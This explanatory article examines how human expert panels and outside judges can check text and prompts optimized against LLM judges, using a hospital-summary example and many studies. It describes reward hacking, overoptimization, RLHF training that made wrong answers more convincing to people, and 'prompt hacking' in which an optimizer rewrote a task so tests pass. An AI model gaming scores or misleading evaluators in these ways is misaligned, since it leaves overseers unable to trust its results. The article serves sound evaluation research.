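# Human expert panels as the final check on optimized text

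## Why optimized text needs a check and why people are asked to provide it

An expert panel is a group of people trained in a text's subject who judge the text independently, usually without knowing which system wrote it. Developers of AI systems often use such a panel as the final check on optimized text, which is text that someone has chosen or revised repeatedly because it scored well on some measure. The term also covers prompts (the written instructions given to a language model) that someone has improved in the same way. The measure is usually automatic, because the search needs more scores than people could readily supply. An automatic score can rise while the text gets no better, so the panel judges whether the improvement is real.

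### The optimization loop

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarize the notes on each patient's stay for the doctor who takes over the patient's care. The first prompt is a single line asking for a summary. To improve it, the hospital's software team sets up a program that runs the prompt on some sets of notes and scores the summaries. A second language model reads the prompt, the summaries and their scores, and drafts a revised prompt. The program scores the revision on the same notes and keeps it if the average score has gone up. These steps repeat from the better version until the budget runs out, and the team then takes the prompt with the highest score.

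Real optimizers follow the same cycle with more bookkeeping. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that tries each revision on a small batch of tasks, then on a larger set only if it beats the prompt it came from. The optimizer picks the next prompt to revise from all those that do best on at least one task, because a search that always revises the single best prompt tends to get stuck. In one question-answering system, the optimizer turned a one-sentence prompt into a long set of instructions with worked examples.

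Prompt optimization is now an ordinary product feature. *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)*, documentation from the data-software company Databricks, shows how to run GEPA in a few lines of code with a language model as the scorer. Databricks advises users to make sure their scorers measure what they care about. This advice appears under the heading for runs that show no improvement, but a poor scorer does at least as much harm in a run that shows a large improvement.

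For some tasks, the scorer can simply check that the answer matches the key or that the code passes its tests. No such check exists for the quality of a hospital-notes summary, so the team in the example uses an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade or compare texts. Here it rates each summary from 0 to 100 against written criteria such as completeness and clarity. LLM judges are cheaper and faster than people, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong ones matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. It also lists known faults. The order of two texts can affect a judge's comparison, and judges favour their own writing and familiar text. Their agreement with people also varies with the task and the people's expertise.

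### True quality, what evaluators say, and the proxy score

Suppose the hospital's loop raises the judge's average rating from 70 to 85. Interpreting this gain requires distinguishing three quantities. True quality is what the developer wants from the text, which in the hospital means a summary that the next doctor can safely act on. Human evaluation consists of the ratings or choices of people who read the text. The proxy score is the automatic measure that the optimization raises, and the 15-point gain is in this measure alone.

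Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, drew this three-way distinction for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly with the second. The reward model is the proxy, and it picks up the raters' weaknesses because it learns from their ratings. If hurried people tend to approve confident prose, the reward model will rate confident prose highly too. Wen and colleagues also reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators, though others have since disputed the experiment.

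A prompt loop changes the language model's instructions and not the model itself, but the same three quantities apply. Nobody observes one of them, true quality, directly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls it an idealization that independent tests or expert review can only approximate. Wen and colleagues treat the careful judgment of several experts with no time limit as the usual way to establish it, and note that such judgments cost too much to use in training.

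### How selection collects a judge's errors

A candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus an error. The loop keeps candidates with high scores, and a score can be high because the quality is high or because the error is. The share of the winner's lead that comes from error depends on how widely quality and error each vary. If they are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, then on average half of a high scorer's lead over the average candidate is error. If the errors spread half as widely as the quality does, the share drops to a fifth. Every judge whose errors differ between candidates therefore overrates the candidates it selects, even if it is right on average across all texts.

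Some scoring errors are harmless. Wahi points out that a judge that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all candidates correctly. Errors do damage when they are tied to a feature of the text, such as a phrase the judge favours, because the next revision can reproduce that feature and later revisions can build on it.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, observed this with ordinary tools. A language model wrote eight candidate programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two best programs from each round seeded the next. Half of the score came from tests that the search could use and half from an LLM judge in a widely used evaluation package, set up as its documentation recommends. Gozel also kept hidden tests that played no part in the selection. One task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. In the first run, 90 of the 96 candidates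 scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests, as did 93 of 96 in the second. The winning program merged ranges that do not touch. The judge quoted the faulty line in its written verdict and gave it as a reason for full marks.

Two of Gozel's four tasks, however, showed no gap, because the model wrote correct programs from the start. On the task where the larger judge failed, a smaller one let through only 4 bad candidates out of 96. The difference depended on whether the judge could solve the task itself. The smaller judge solved the range-merging problem in all three attempts, while the larger one solved it in only one of three.

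*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) offers a cleaner test of the cause by training a model on mathematics problems with two different rewards. When the reward was an LLM judge's approval, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. When the same algorithm and data were used but the reward was matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate did not inflate. The inflation therefore came from using the judge as the target rather than from the training method.

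In a prompt loop, the same thing can happen through wording alone. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a case from commercial document review. A language model flagged faulty contract clauses and explained each flag, and an LLM judge decided whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer revised the prompt so that the model wrapped every explanation in a fixed preamble full of the vocabulary the judge weighted most heavily. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects did not change. The exact percentages are imprecise because Wahi's test suites were small, most of them under 20 cases, and each figure comes from a single run. But repeat runs of an unchanged suite typically differed by one case at most, far less than the 57-point rise.

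The usual precaution against misleading gains is to test the winning prompt on new examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical loop that drafts revisions from the training examples the model got wrong, picks a winner on a validation set, and runs it on a separate test set. This final test catches prompts that work only on the examples used to develop them, but it doesn't correct for a judge's bias toward certain words if the same judge scores the new examples.

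### Why developers turn to people

An alternative is to repair the judge. Gozel tested a promising repair, in which the judge solves the task first and accepts only candidates that match its own solution. This eliminated the bad candidates on the range-merging task. On a second task, where the judge's own solution was wrong, the number of bad candidates rose from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The repair hardly makes sense for a summary of hospital notes, because there is no single right summary to compare candidates with.

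So developers look for a different kind of measure, and human judgment is the obvious candidate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, credits human graders with "gold standard quality" and recommends calibrating LLM judges against experts. It also calls human graders expensive and slow, and Anthropic's developer documentation says of human grading, "Avoid if possible." *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. Under this reasonable division of labour, software does the searching and people check a small part of what it finds.

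A gold standard is the judgment that evaluators treat as correct when they check other measures against it. The term describes how the judgment is used, so the judgment can still contain errors. Whether it should be used this way depends on two properties that people often confuse.

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same text agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Validity is how closely a judgment tracks the quality it is meant to measure. High reliability is not evidence of validity, because people who overlook the same flaws will agree with one another. The distinction also applies to machines. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable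 but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found something close to a panel that is reliable without being valid. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks, to mark errors in model outputs. Agreement was good by a measure that corrects for chance, ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make some outputs more assertive and others more hesitant, and carefully checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers had missed factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive text. The example is imperfect because agreement was lowest on the errors that people missed, and the crowdworkers were judged against the researchers' own reading. In a starker, imaginary case, five doctors at the hospital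 read a fluent summary that leaves out a drug allergy. None of them has seen the original notes, and all five approve it. Their agreement is no evidence that the summary includes every allergy that could kill the patient.

### The argument for the panel as final arbiter

The hospital team now has an old prompt, a new prompt and a 15-point gain in the judge's rating. It runs both prompts on the same patients' notes and asks doctors which of the two summaries for each patient is better, showing them unlabelled and in random order. If the doctors favour the new summaries, the team adopts the new prompt. Concluding from the doctors' preference that the new prompt is better requires seven premises.

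1. The panel stands outside the loop. Neither these doctors' ratings nor a model trained to imitate them steered the search. Otherwise their own blind spots are among the errors that selection may already have collected.
2. The panel answers the right question. Asked which summary is better, a doctor may pick the one that reads better, when the hospital needs to know which one a colleague can safely act on.
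3. Its members can recognize quality. A surgeon may be a poor judge of a summary for a psychiatric patient, and a medical degree does not by itself make anyone good at spotting omissions.
4. Its verdict is repeatable. The same doctors a month later, or other doctors with similar training, would come to much the same conclusion.
5. There are enough judgments. Three doctors and ten patients can favour the new prompt by luck. More doctors and more patients shrink that risk, though they leave untouched any mistake that all the doctors share.
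6. Optimization has not increased the panel's errors. Doctors may catch most of the bad summaries that the old prompt produces and fewer of those from the new one, if the polish that raised the judge's rating also makes mistakes harder for a human reader to notice.
7. What matters is visible in the text. A missing allergy leaves no mark on the summary. To catch it, a doctor needs the original notes, and for some failures even those are not enough, because they show only in what later happens to the patient.

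## What a panel outside the optimization loop can reveal

The first premise is that the doctors are outside the optimization loop. A judge outside the loop can reveal a gain that exists only in the proxy score, even if it judges no better than the one inside.

### Why an outside judge reports a smaller gain

If we treat the hospital's 15-point gain as a high scorer's lead over the average candidate, and again assume that quality and the LLM judge's errors vary equally and independently, then on average 7.5 of the 15 points are real improvement and 7.5 are error. A second judge scoring the same summaries may make errors just as large. But if those errors are unrelated to the first judge's, the search could not have selected for them, and they average out over enough summaries. The second judge's scores would therefore show a gain of about 7.5 points.

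A consistently harsh second judge doesn't distort the comparison, because a constant error cancels out, but errors shared with the first judge do. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second judge's scores show an average gain of 11.25 points, and with a correlation of 1 they show the full 15. A large gap between the gains in the inside and outside scores is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a small gap may only mean that both judges make the same mistakes.

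### The college-essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with people as the outside judges in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Reward hacking means raising a score without raising the quality it stands for. They started with 23 personal essays by college applicants, taken from a 2019 collection and so almost certainly written without help from language models. One copy of a language model, the judge, graded each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. A second copy of the same model, the author, rewrote the essay in response. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original.

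The researchers ran the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4, and much stronger models have since superseded both. Unlike the hospital's program, this loop kept every revision, even those that scored lower, so selecting the highest-scoring revisions could not have inflated the scores.

Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators through the freelancing site Upwork to score the essays. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Each first graded trial essays of known quality, such as the work of a professional essayist or a middle-school pupil. Three annotators then graded each essay by the same written criteria as the LLM judge. No annotator saw two versions from the same chain of revisions, so nobody could reward an essay for visible attempts to improve it.

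With GPT-3.5, the human raters and the LLM judge gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did. The judge's scores then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round.

One published example shows how this can happen. A student describes walking to school through heavy rain for a choral-speaking practice and finding that most of the team has not turned up. In the original, the student "felt a shadow enveloping me". In the first rewrite, "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered". The rewrite added almost no new detail, but the judge's mark for details rose from 5 to 8. The judge's feedback also called for deeper reflection, so the author added two sentences after the essay's original closing joke about what the experience had taught the student about leadership. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9.

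Only on conventions, meaning grammar and punctuation, did the people's scores keep rising from round to round along with the judge's, so a developer who wanted only clean grammar would have learned little from this panel. On depth, details and style, the people's scores stopped rising after one round or fell. This is probably because language models and humanities teachers apply much the same rules about commas but can easily differ over what makes writing vivid.

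The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The judge still gave higher scores than the people did in the middle rounds, but the people's scores rose towards the end instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

### What a fresh copy of the judge can do

Pan and colleagues also looked for the cause. They showed the author and the judge either the last round or the last three rounds of the exchange, in all four combinations, for a total of 92 chains of revisions per model. With GPT-3.5, a clear gap between the judge and people appeared when both roles saw the same amount of history, and it was wider at three rounds than at one. When the amounts differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers hypothesize that a model given the same history in both roles misreads the criteria in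 the same way, so the author makes exactly the mistakes that the judge overlooks. The 23 essays in each combination may have been too few to detect a modest gap.

For a developer, the most useful comparison was with a third copy of the model, called the offline judge. It had the same instructions as the judge in the loop, but it scored one essay at a time with no history, and its scores never reached the author. For the GPT-3.5 essays, its scores stayed close to those of the 23 educated readers, who were paid $25 an hour, so a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 exposed much the same inflation as they did. In this experiment, the outside judge's separation from the conversation mattered more than whether it was human.

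A team that runs a loop of this kind should try a fresh copy of its judge before it hires anyone. A fresh copy removes errors that come from the conversation, but it repeats any error that the model makes every time. Gozel's larger judge, for instance, usually failed to solve the range-merging task, and a clean start would not have fixed that. The team also needs a way to tell whether the fresh copy is good enough. Pan and colleagues could tell because people had graded the same essays.

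### When the panel has taught the judge

An older experiment complicates the idea of standing outside the loop. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to train a model that summarizes Reddit posts, with people choosing between pairs of summaries. This summarizer's full reward for a summary was

R = r − β log(π / π₀)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the summarizer gives to that summary, and π₀ is the probability that it gave before this training began. The second term penalizes summaries that the original model would hardly ever have written, and β sets the size of the penalty. A smaller β lets the summarizer chase the score harder.

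The researchers trained a series of summarizers with different values of β and asked their labellers, who had been choosing between summaries, to compare each one's output with the summaries that the Reddit posters had written themselves. The labellers liked the summaries more after light optimization, but less and less as optimization got heavier, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. This is an example of overoptimization, which means raising a proxy score past the point where true quality stops improving or falls.

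Two figures help locate the turning point. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company's own account of the work, reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones. Higher scores were a warning sign. The researchers also measured each model's distance from the original model by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The project's two final summarizers had distances of 14 and 18. A badly overoptimized one had a distance of 250, and its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Rejecting that summary takes no expertise, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler failures.

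Selecting summaries without any training could also go too far. Stiennon and colleagues drew many summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, an older measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model, because a better proxy allows more optimization before quality falls.

The labellers who exposed the decline had also supplied the reward model's training data, so they were not fully outside the loop. They could still expose it because the errors came from the reward model, which had been trained on a narrow range of summaries, so its scores for unusual ones were unreliable. They were less able to notice preferences of their own that the model had learned correctly. For example, they tended to prefer longer summaries, and the summarizers drifted to the maximum length.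 Adjusting for length reduced the larger summarizer's win rate against the human-written summaries from 70% to 65%. It is debatable whether that preference was a mistake, since a longer summary covers more.

A clearer mistake occurred in the company's previous project. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2* reports that labellers strongly preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, and also preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text. The researchers read the same material and disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The labellers wanted to work fast, so they used a quick rule: "if the summary copies, then select it." The model had learned to please people who used that rule, and those same people would have judged it a success. For the 2020 project, OpenAI trained its labellers closely, and they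 agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The common advice to calibrate an LLM judge against experts is sound, but calibration brings those experts' habits into the optimization loop. If the hospital adjusts its judge until it matches the ratings of five doctors, other doctors should give the final verdict. A team that revises its prompt after each verdict and returns to the same panel also brings that panel into the loop, though more slowly.

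### Stronger models in place of people

Research on overoptimization needs many human judgments, which are expensive, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton named this cost as a major challenge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model supplied the preferences used to train smaller reward models, and it then scored the results. The gold model's score again rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes as recurring in RLHF training runs. The gold model is correct by definition, because its preferences are the target. It is therefore useful for studying how a proxy drifts from its target, but it cannot show whether people would agree with the gold model.

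Several 2026 studies make a similar substitution in rubric-based training, where no such definition is available. An LLM judge receives a list of criteria for each question, and the model is rewarded for the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and again with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as the outside reference. At regular intervals, they measured the share, by weight, of criteria with newly earned credit that all three reference models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B,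 it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the two scores over time. Every 20 training steps, it graded the model's answers to new medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training judge, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. Much like Pan's offline judge, GPT-4o-mini was grading unfamiliar questions and had no prior conversation with the model. Its scores still rose steadily because the model had learned to exploit errors that recur throughout GPT-4o-mini's grading.

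Sonnet's scores could have been wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would shift Sonnet's whole curve up or down, so it could not make that curve fall while the other rose. They concede that Sonnet's errors could change as the answers change, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit. This makes a real decline much more likely than a scoring error.

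Even a judge independent of the training judge can depend on the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their three reference models to compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the stronger judge. When given the rubric, the three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, so the model learned to include more.

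The comparison is imperfect because the instructions for judging without the rubric listed conciseness among five qualities to score and asked for special attention to factual errors. It still shows a limit of the essay experiment. Pan's annotators used the LLM judge's own criteria, which is a good way to catch a judge misapplying those criteria but a poor way to find out what the criteria omit.

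*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the training judge and tracks how the model comes to exploit them. The researchers chose these biases, so they know which errors to look for, but the method cannot reveal a bias that nobody has thought of.

These results don't show that people would have agreed with the reference models. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare their panel of three models with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 pass-or-fail judgments in each field. The panel's joint verdict scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight, and each model alone scored about the same. These scores are within the range of agreement between human experts on similar tasks. But the answers in that test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody had optimized them against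 a rubric. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that training later exploited heavily, scored 76.3 for medicine and 74.5 for science on the same test, only four to six points lower. A good score on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge, including any of the reference models, will be accurate on optimized ones.

Neither Mahmoud's team nor Yang's had people grade the optimized answers. Human experts might have been more lenient than the models, particularly about length, since Stiennon's labellers liked longer summaries. They might also have found dangerous advice that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all missed, which would mean the true decline was worse than the studies measured.

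## Checking the judge and checking the gain are different tests

The second premise is that the panel answers the right question. A hospital team with a new prompt and a few hours of doctors' time could ask any of three things:

- Does the LLM judge agree with doctors about ordinary summaries? This checks the judge.
- Do doctors prefer the new prompt's summaries to the old prompt's? This checks the gain.
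- Are the new summaries good enough to use on the wards? This checks fitness for use.

A favourable answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The new prompt could be a real improvement and still leave an allergy out of one summary in twenty. A judge that agrees with doctors about ordinary summaries can also be badly wrong about summaries optimized to score well with it.

### How a judge can pass its check and fail in the loop

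Suppose that one in ten of the old prompt's summaries ends with the line "All allergies and medications reviewed" instead of listing them. The judge passes every summary with this line. Doctors accept it only for the 18% of patients who have no allergies and take no medication. On summaries without the line, the judge and the doctors agree 98% of the time. Because the line raises the pass rate, the optimizer selects a new prompt that produces it in nine summaries out of ten.

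| Type of summary | Old prompt: number | Old prompt: judge and doctors agree | New prompt: number | New prompt: judge and doctors agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lists | 900 | 882 | 100 | 98 |
| Closing line instead of lists | 100 | 18 | 900 | 162 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 1,000 | 260 (26%) |

A team that checked the judge on the old prompt's summaries would find 90% agreement with the doctors and might reasonably trust it. On the new prompt's summaries, the same judge is wrong 74% of the time. The judge's and the doctors' standards are the same, but the mix of summaries has changed.

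The first check did contain a warning, since 82 of its 100 disagreements involve the closing line, but a single agreement figure hides that pattern. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting web pages cited by AI search tools, recommends reporting the patterns of disagreement and the judge's separate accuracy rates on good and bad items. This is good advice, although a team that checked only 50 summaries would see about five disagreements and could easily miss what four of them had in common.

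### Agreement on average and the ability to choose

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a related problem in real data. In best-of-n selection, a system generates several responses to one prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Landesberg treated the dataset's reference score for each response as the truth, while acknowledging that it is only a proxy for quality.

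Across all the responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. To see why the two differ, split each score into two parts:

score = average for that prompt + this response's difference from that average

Some prompts get poor responses from every model, and a judge can reach a fairly high overall correlation with the reference scores by giving all of those responses low scores. But a prompt's average score is the same for all four candidates, so it can't help the judge choose between them. In Landesberg's data, prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

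The practical measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge delivers:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Landesberg found that adding deliberately bad responses to the data raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge had not improved. A check that includes many easy cases will therefore overstate how well the judge can tell similar responses apart. Landesberg also calibrated five judges by rescaling their scores to match the reference. On average, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot change which response comes first.

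Better judges had higher recovery, with GPT-5.2 reaching 69.4% on a sample of 500 prompts. In one test, asking the judge to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a small test with four candidates per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately. A developer can't assume either format is safer without testing the judge on the kind of choice it will make.

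Random errors in judging individual patients matter less in a prompt loop than in best-of-n selection. The loop compares prompts by their average scores over many patients, so these errors tend to cancel out, and even a weak judge may rank two prompts correctly given enough patients. Averaging does not remove errors in how the judge scores features that a prompt produces repeatedly, such as the closing line. Landesberg studied only a single round of selection, so the figures don't show how much worse a judge becomes after many rounds.

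### What people were asked in two studies of prompt optimization

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer that needs no answer key. An LLM judge compares the outputs of two prompts on the same inputs, and the optimizer tallies the wins and periodically writes variations on the leading prompt. For questions typed into a search engine, the researchers used Llama 3.3 both to guide the optimization and to score the final answers. They recognized that this was circular, so they added a human check.

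They chose 20 questions on which Llama had given different scores to answers from their optimizer and a rival one. Ten graduate students, none of them authors, saw both answers in random order without knowing their origin and chose the better one using the same criteria as Llama. On average, 87% of the students agreed with Llama's ranking.

This checks the judge but not the gain, because both answers in each pair came from optimized prompts. The students never compared an optimized prompt's answers with those of the prompt it replaced. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the students preferred their optimizer's answers to the rival's. The choice of questions favoured agreement, because it excluded every pair that Llama had scored equally, even if the students would have seen a clear difference. The students cast 200 votes, but on only 20 questions. Ten votes on one pair establish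 what people think of that pair but are weak evidence of what they would think of another.

The result may not carry over to other tasks either. On reasoning problems where two prompts led to different answers, Llama picked the correct one 89% of the time for one type of puzzle but only 59% for questions about geometric shapes, where guessing would score 50%. Wu and colleagues concede that their optimizer optimizes for quality as the judge measures it and may favour a style that the judge scores highly.

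In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve the two prompts of an agent that searches a document collection and writes reports with citations. LLM judges supplied most of the score, which rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 new tasks. To check the judges, one author labelled 48 pairs, each a claim and its cited source, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The published comparison covers 45 of these pairs.

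The author and the judge agreed 80% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, with a kappa of 0.60. Kappa measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed 77.8% of the time on whether the source was relevant, but kappa was only 0.23.

This too is a check of the judges, and nobody compared an old report with a new one. That matters because the judge was more lenient than the author about factual support. They disagreed on nine of the 45 pairs, and in seven of those the judge accepted a source that the author rejected, typically one on the right topic that didn't back up the specific claim. Overall, the judge accepted five more pairs than the author did, or 11 percentage points more, while the new prompts raised the factual-support score by 9.5 points. If the judge was equally lenient towards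 old and new reports, its leniency cancels out and the gain is real. If the new prompts led the agent to cite more sources that are merely on topic, leniency could account for much of the gain. Nine disagreements are too few to show which happened.

Lumer and colleagues call their check a spot-check and recommend a larger one with several annotators on the optimized outputs. They also rescored 12 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company, and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. This makes it less likely that the judges were favouring text from their own company's models, but a second model is a limited substitute for a person. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on criteria with graded scores, two different kinds of automatic judge agreed more with each other than with human labels.

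In the same study, the average factual-support score after optimization was 0.62 out of 1, and 59 of the 200 tasks that the researchers examined closely scored below 0.5. Someone who needs reliable citations might accept that the new prompts are better and still refuse to use the agent.

### Tuning the judge to match people

Some teams use human labels to tune the judge as well as to check it. They then need to test the judge on fresh items, just as they would an optimized prompt. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories that senior engineers had scored from 1 to 5. After tuning, the judge gave exactly the same score as the engineers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, which included those 15, agreement was 51.9%. These percentages correspond to 12 of the 15 and 28 of the 54, so the judge matched the engineers on only 16 of the 39 directories outside the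 tuning set, or 41%.

People had scored only the original 15 directories, and a model calibrated on the engineers' scores had labelled the other 39, so the drop may not reflect lower agreement with people. Some of it probably comes from overfitting, meaning that the judge had learned the peculiarities of the original 15, and some may come from mistakes in the model's labels. Wahi acknowledges the problem, and the data cannot separate the two causes.

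Testing on held-out items is the right remedy, though the samples are often very small. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge tuned on 20 labelled examples and tested on 10 others, where its alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With only 10 test examples, one or two could account for the difference.

### Studies that compared the outputs themselves

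A single set of human comparisons can check both the judge and the gain. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Better with Experience*, built a system that writes Community Notes for health posts on X. These notes are short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts. An LLM judge reviews each attempt, and the system stores lessons from the review for later posts. In the evaluation, an LLM judge preferred the system's notes to those X users had written for the same posts in 89.6% of cases. In a blinded check, that judge agreed with the majority of human raters 91% of the time. If that rate held across the whole evaluation, people would have preferred the system's notes in at least 80% of cases, even if they had favored the X users' note in every disagreement.

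The comparison was with human-written notes, not an earlier version of the system, so it doesn't show how much the stored lessons contributed.

Fu and colleagues also ran an audit in which people saw the judge's verdict and reasons before deciding whether the verdict was accurate. The reviewers approved 98 of 100 verdicts. This higher figure is less informative, because a person may accept a well-argued verdict that they would not have reached alone. Panel members should therefore record their own choice before they see the judge's.

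*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to the comparison the hospital needs. In a blinded comparison on 150 prompts, people and LLM judges chose between a model's responses from before and after training. The researchers present this as a supplementary check, not a statistically powered evaluation, but it directly tests whether the trained model's responses are better.

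### Reading the prompt

When the optimized text is a prompt, people can also read the prompt itself. For *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) asked 16 researchers and engineers at their own company to rate prompts for readability, maintainability and whether they specified requirements at a sensible level of detail, without telling them which optimizer had produced each prompt. Prompts from the paper's own optimizer averaged 3.53 out of 6, and those from TextGrad, a rival, averaged 2.60.

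The sample covered only ten tasks, with three ratings for each prompt, and the raters hardly agreed, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The direction of the result is still plausible, since TextGrad's prompts had grown to nearly 15 times their original length on average. But the raters judged how easy the prompts are to maintain, and a prompt that is easy to maintain can still produce bad summaries.

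Reading a prompt is more useful for finding out how it got its score. Singhal and colleagues describe "prompt hacking", in which an optimizer makes a test easier to pass by changing the task. One prompt had asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. Every response that follows the new instruction passes the original test, but the user can no longer get 50 sentences or 80. Someone who saw only a 65-sentence response would find nothing wrong with it.

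An LLM judge flagged this kind of behaviour in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from the researchers' optimizer. No person checked these verdicts, and the judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts. The gap between the two optimizers is therefore more credible than either percentage.

A reader can spot a suspicious passage in a prompt, but it takes an experiment to find out what the passage does. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt from Lumer's team were training questions with memorized answers, which would lead any reader to suspect that memorization explained the high score. When the team tested the prompt on those questions, its gain was 0.090, about the same as the 0.079 on unfamiliar topics. The memorized answers had made the prompt longer without helping it.

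### A direct test of the gain

To check its gain, the hospital should first freeze both prompts and then draw a random sample of patients whose notes were not used to write the prompts, choose between them or tune the judge. Otherwise, the measured gain may be too high. In Lumer's results, the gain on the 24 tasks used to pick the winning prompt was 0.202, more than two and a half times the gain on new topics. The researchers attribute most of the difference to picking the highest of several noisy scores.

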